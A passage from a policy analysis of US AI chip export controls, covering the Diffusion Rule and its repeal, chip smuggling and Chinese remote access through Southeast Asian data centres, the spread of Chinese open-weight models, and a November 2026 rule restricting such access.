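Southeast Asia may soon provide a better test of whether buyers switch to Chinese chips than the Diffusion Rule did, because buyers there now face an actual interruption in supply. According to Rhodium Group, the BIS rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, most of them in the region. Tanner writes in *Nvidia’s manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA* that Nvidia has also reportedly had Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers halt deliveries of its servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Malaysia will be difficult to interpret, though,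 because its government was leaning toward Huawei before the shipments stopped. A new Ascend order from Thailand or Indonesia would be stronger evidence that a shortage of American chips sends buyers to China.

### Chinese models on American chips

Bresnick and his co-authors argue that American data centres are already helping Chinese models spread. The data centres' owners rent computing power to inference providers, which run models for other businesses for a fee. American providers such as Together AI and Fireworks offer Chinese models, and Nvidia publishes resources to help customers run them. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model.

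The Trump administration wants the world to use both American chips and American models. Bresnick and his co-authors think that its success in spreading the chips is undermining its effort to spread the models, because every new American data centre abroad can also run DeepSeek. Wider use of Chinese models increases China's influence and earns money for its AI companies. The November 2026 rule restricts Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad, but American data centres still rent to inference providers that serve Chinese models.

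This makes the Diffusion Rule's likely effect on models harder to predict. Caps might have annoyed governments into choosing Chinese models, as critics feared, but they would also have left middle-tier countries with fewer chips to run them on. Both effects could have been small, because a business in Brazil can use a Chinese model hosted in Virginia, and a new data centre in São Paulo can run American models as easily as Chinese ones. The article shows that Chinese models can spread without Chinese chips, but not that exporting more American chips makes customers prefer Chinese models.

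US chip controls have never limited what American companies can buy at home, yet an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy. The committee attributes this to the models' low cost, the ability to customise them, and performance close to that of the leading systems, and says that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and quality. A company in Jakarta or Nairobi has the same reasons to choose a Chinese model, and a lower price may matter more to it. Large-scale adoption of Chinese models therefore doesn't require export controls, though controls could still add to demand, especially when Washington cuts off access to American models, as it did in June 2026.

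The use of open-weight models in third countries is hard to count because private copies leave few public traces. The committee found much of the use difficult to track even inside the United States. A list of providers shows where a model is available but not who uses it. Individual projects provide better evidence, such as the national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that build on Alibaba's Qwen. Their developers could examine and adapt Qwen's weights, which they could not do with a closed American model, even if they had more Nvidia chips.

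Export controls may have encouraged this openness indirectly. Patel and colleagues say that Chinese companies release their models' weights partly because they lack the chips to serve everyone themselves and need others to run the models. With more compute, these companies could keep their models closed and serve customers directly. The shortage comes from the controls on China, which predate the Diffusion Rule and outlasted it. The House Homeland Security Committee also calls the release of open weights a deliberate strategy by Beijing to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI, and says that China has begun to make money from it.

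## How did analysts weigh lost customers against chips reaching China?

A cap on chip exports to Malaysia costs American companies some business there, whether or not anyone in Malaysia is helping China. The benefit to Washington depends on how much American computing power would otherwise end up serving Chinese companies, and none of the existing estimates of that amount is firm.

### How much American computing power serves China?

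Smuggling is the simpler form of diversion. A buyer in a third country orders chips that it can legally own, then ships them to China or resells them to someone who does. Gregory Allen, who directed the AI centre at CSIS, called Singapore a massive source of smuggling to China. He said this in CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a podcast from the day the Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule.

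Smugglers don't report their sales, so any total is partly guesswork. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary from December, says that Chinese companies and the Chinese military have $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Allen (2025), in *China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, prices a leading AI chip at $25,000 to $60,000. At those prices, $10 billion would buy roughly 170,000 to 400,000 chips. Some may never have entered China, because Chinese companies can control chips in data centres elsewhere.

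Remote access, such as ByteDance's leasing of data centre capacity in Malaysia, leaves the chips where they are. US law allowed such access for years. BIS concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported more than $21 billion of investment in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and said that Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity on five- to seven-year contracts. It also counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

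ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated in October 2026 that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Both projections predate BIS's November rule to stop the practice.

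Even using the lower number, Chinese companies were getting about twice as much computing power from rented chips abroad as Huawei added in 2025. This assumes that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, in which case all the AI chips SemiAnalysis thought Huawei shipped that year would equal fewer than 500,000 H100s. Remote access also appears to provide more computing power than smuggling, although the smuggling estimate is too rough to be sure.

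### Could a cap win customers too?

Allen thought the Diffusion Rule could attract countries as well as repel them. His model was the agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati technology company G42. Emirati diplomats had told him that their country was willing to cut its AI ties with China because it considered American technology so much better. The rule similarly offered every middle-tier country a larger chip allocation if its government agreed to move away from Chinese AI technology. It would also speed up small purchases, at a time when BIS was holding up orders for as few as a dozen chips.

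Allen expected many middle-tier governments to be pleased. Some were not, including India and Israel, which complained about their exclusion from the top group.

He also doubted that the caps would cost Nvidia any sales. Every chip that TSMC could make already had more than one willing buyer, and Nvidia had not told investors to expect lower revenue. The rule would instead send more of the chips to the United States and to countries it trusted. This is a good answer to Villasenor's fear that American chipmakers would earn less abroad and so have less to invest, at least while chips are scarce. But a developer in Jakarta who can't get Nvidia chips still needs a supplier, even if Nvidia's total sales don't fall.

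CNAS supported the rule's security aims with more reservations. In *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), comments published two weeks before companies had to comply, CNAS said the rule could help preserve the American lead and that even a short pause in controls could let buyers stockpile and smuggle chips. But the rule's complexity and breadth had worried foreign partners, and CNAS urged officials to write only rules they had the staff to enforce.

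CNAS would have kept something like a cap on chips for countries able to overtake the United States in AI, and named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. This concern was separate from chips reaching China, since a Gulf state with enough chips could become a rival without passing any on. Other countries would still have had easy access to small quantities. CNAS also wanted to keep the rule's controls on model weights, which it thought would stop adversaries from training leading models on rented chips. If the administration dropped those controls, CNAS wanted it to at least make cloud companies check the identity of customers renting enough computing power to train such models.

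### Control, promotion and leverage

A week before the compliance date, Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) described the rule as a compromise between three goals: control (keeping the most powerful AI in the United States and a few allied countries), promotion (selling American AI widely), and leverage (trading access to chips for concessions from other governments). These goals conflict because Washington loses its leverage if anyone can buy the chips, while refusing to sell them undermines promotion.

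The article considers four replacements for the rule. One keeps the country tiers, and each of the others puts one goal first.

The United States would have the most control if it kept a monopoly by requiring licences for exports to every country, including allies. American companies would then struggle to find enough electricity, because they need the power available in countries such as Australia, Canada and Norway. Cloud companies also need data centres near their customers, partly because some countries require data to stay within their borders. Japan and the Netherlands, angry at losing access to chips, might stop cooperating on controls over chipmaking equipment, which would help China catch up.

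Repeal without replacement would do the most to promote American exports. Oracle favoured this approach, which it called "flooding the zone". The Carnegie Endowment article objects that smuggling would continue, and that much of the industry might move to countries that offer subsidies and light regulation but do not share American interests, including the Gulf states. Washington would also give up bargaining leverage. Restricting only the latest smuggling centres would not work for long. After the 2023 controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, and the article predicts that it would move again, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America.

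The last alternative was to bargain with each country separately. Washington might trade chips for lower tariffs, more military spending or a promise to stop investing in Chinese AI. But the Biden administration had needed months to help arrange the Microsoft deal with G42, and never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government. The State and Commerce departments could not manage dozens of such negotiations at once along with thousands of licences. Washington could also give away valuable technology for minor concessions such as soybean purchases, or lose customers to China by asking for too much.

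So the article accepts that controls can push buyers toward China, but expects this mainly when Washington shuts countries out or bargains too hard. It recommends keeping the tiers with five changes:

- **More favoured countries.** Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole European Union could join the top group.
- **A way up.** Washington would tell middle-tier governments that they could earn promotion to the top group, without specifying the price in advance.
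- **Smaller orders without a licence.** The yearly limit per company would fall from about 1,700 H100-equivalents to about 300, then double in each of the next three years.
- **More chips for India.** Its size and importance justified a higher allocation, which it could raise further by agreement.
- **No 7% limit.** Approved American cloud companies could divide their foreign capacity among middle-tier countries as they liked, within the overall limits.

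Four of these changes would reduce the burden on customers. The last one addresses Villasenor's objection to the 7% limit. Carnegie thought that limit added little security, given the 25% cap and the rule's security standards.

Carnegie proposed a tougher licence-free limit than Biden's, starting at 300 instead of 1,700 and doubling each year. It argued that 1,700 was more than most research projects and small businesses needed, and that a smuggler could set up several shell companies and order the maximum through each. Biden's rule already counted subsidiaries together, but that would have helped only if BIS knew who owned them. Carnegie's cut would have been short-lived, because its limit would have reached 2,400 after three years, well above the original. Chips were improving more slowly than the limit would have risen, so the number of chips a buyer could order would also have grown.

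The Trump administration repealed the Diffusion Rule without replacing it and made separate deals with the Gulf states. The deal with the Emirates envisaged imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, whereas the rule would ordinarily have allowed the country 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years.

### Supplying partners while keeping the lead

By July 2025 the caps were gone, and CNAS had shifted its emphasis from limiting exports to promoting them. In CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), Janet Egan argues that Washington had relied too much on restriction. The caps had shown other governments that Washington was willing and able to control their access to compute. Egan thinks the resulting distrust could increase demand for alternatives, which China might eventually supply through its investment in chips.

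Under her plan, the United States and its closest allies would keep the training of leading models to themselves, and other partners would receive enough compute for less demanding work. Washington would help fund American AI projects abroad and negotiate separately with Brazil and India. It would continue its partnerships with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep either from overtaking the United States. CNAS had also wanted in April to stop those two countries from leaping ahead, so this is less of a reversal than it looks.

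The plan gives partners good AI but not the best, which is roughly the position Harithas expected them to resent. Egan hopes useful applications will make governments less eager to train leading models of their own, and that technical protections for private data will ease their worries about sovereignty. That might help with a country like Malaysia, whose prime minister objected to the reach of American courts, but it would not satisfy a government that wants to own the whole system.

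CNAS described chip production in 2026 as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. While chips are scarce, promoting exports to places like Abu Dhabi may also leave fewer for American companies.

Egan's warning about rival supply chains is related to a common argument that controls speed up China's efforts to replace American technology. Allen disputed that argument in his December 2025 testimony, speaking for himself because CSIS takes no policy positions. He argued that selling freely to China does not reliably keep it dependent. China came to dominate solar cells even though the United States put no controls on the equipment for making them. It advanced just as fast in electric cars, with help from Tesla, whose Shanghai factory trained local suppliers that now also serve Tesla's competitors.

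Allen agrees that controls made China want to be self-reliant. In 2019, the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to removing American technology from its production, even though no significant US controls applied to it at the time. But Chinese companies could not necessarily replace American equipment just because they wanted to, and some earlier controls set them back.

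His evidence concerns controls on China and only partly applies to third countries. A middle-tier country can leave American suppliers without building its own chip industry if China has chips to sell, so wanting to switch could matter more there. YMTC's example also suggests that the threat of restriction can be enough to change behaviour. If governments react as YMTC did, withdrawing the caps in May 2025 would not have removed all the distrust they caused.

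### Restricting the Chinese customer

In November 2026 the administration changed its approach during a scandal. The press reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. US officials reportedly suspected her of being a Chinese spy, which Beijing denies. Huang resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, and he told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. On 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist.

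The new rule had taken effect four days earlier. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security issued it as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It controls remote access by requiring a seller to get a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100-equivalents. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres networked to work as one count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work among them.

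The owner of a data centre also needs a licence to take on such a customer later. Owners already serving one had 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS decides each application on its merits. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. ByteDance could presumably use the exemption for TikTok's video feed, but not to train its large language models.

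According to Morrison Foerster, some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable. Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority through the Remote Access Security Act. The IAPS policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the idea but says the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

The other main change requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and lets the Commerce Secretary add more countries. This resembles the cycle that Carnegie predicted, in which each new smuggling route leads to controls on more countries. Brazil, the only Latin American country on the list, is one of those Egan had wanted to draw closer through a partnership.

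Companies with American parents are exempt from these country licences if the seller reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore keep building in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian or Japanese company can. The Diffusion Rule gave a similar advantage to approved cloud companies, but companies from the 18 allies could seek it too. The new exemption favours American companies, the owners that a government worried about American legal power over its data would want to avoid.

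A month before the rule, Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, urged Washington to export advanced compute, "just not to China". But the Chinese and non-Chinese markets overlap. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says that Chinese companies dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia and that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. A host country may therefore lose the tenants who were paying for its data centres, even if it never wanted to help China train a model.

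Chinese companies also expect to suffer. Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans to expand data centres abroad, although it was still assessing the consequences. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that all Chinese companies would have less advanced compute and that Tencent's next models would probably take longer to train. According to Hürriyet Daily News, he also thinks Chinese companies would eventually have to rely on domestic chips.

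Lau's forecast matters for third countries. If Chinese companies lose their rented Nvidia chips, they will probably want more of Huawei's, and Huawei will have fewer to export. Alibaba may also have less cloud capacity to offer customers abroad. The rule could therefore make it harder for a country to switch to Chinese suppliers in the short run, although the extra demand could pay for more Chinese factories in the long run.

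### What would strict enforcement gain?

Rhodium Group compares its strict-enforcement scenarios with a policy in which President Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington would target remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences it had granted for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The table gives American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use.

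| Policy | 2027 | 2030, slow growth in Chinese chipmaking | 2030, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud providers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium says strict enforcement would double the 2027 ratio of American to Chinese computing power, from 6 to 12. If the American total stayed the same, Chinese companies would lose about half their computing power, so remote access, smuggling and H200 sales would together account for roughly that half. This fits IFP's estimate that remote access alone accounts for a third, although the two organisations may count differently.

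The gain from enforcement depends heavily on how fast Chinese chip production grows. If it grows slowly, the American advantage in 2030 is more than three times as large under strict enforcement as under the rental policy. If it grows quickly, the advantage is less than twice as large. Rhodium does not model what third countries would buy, but faster growth in Chinese production also makes it easier for those customers to leave American suppliers.

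Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of technology executives in the White House to keep Washington from committing to either.
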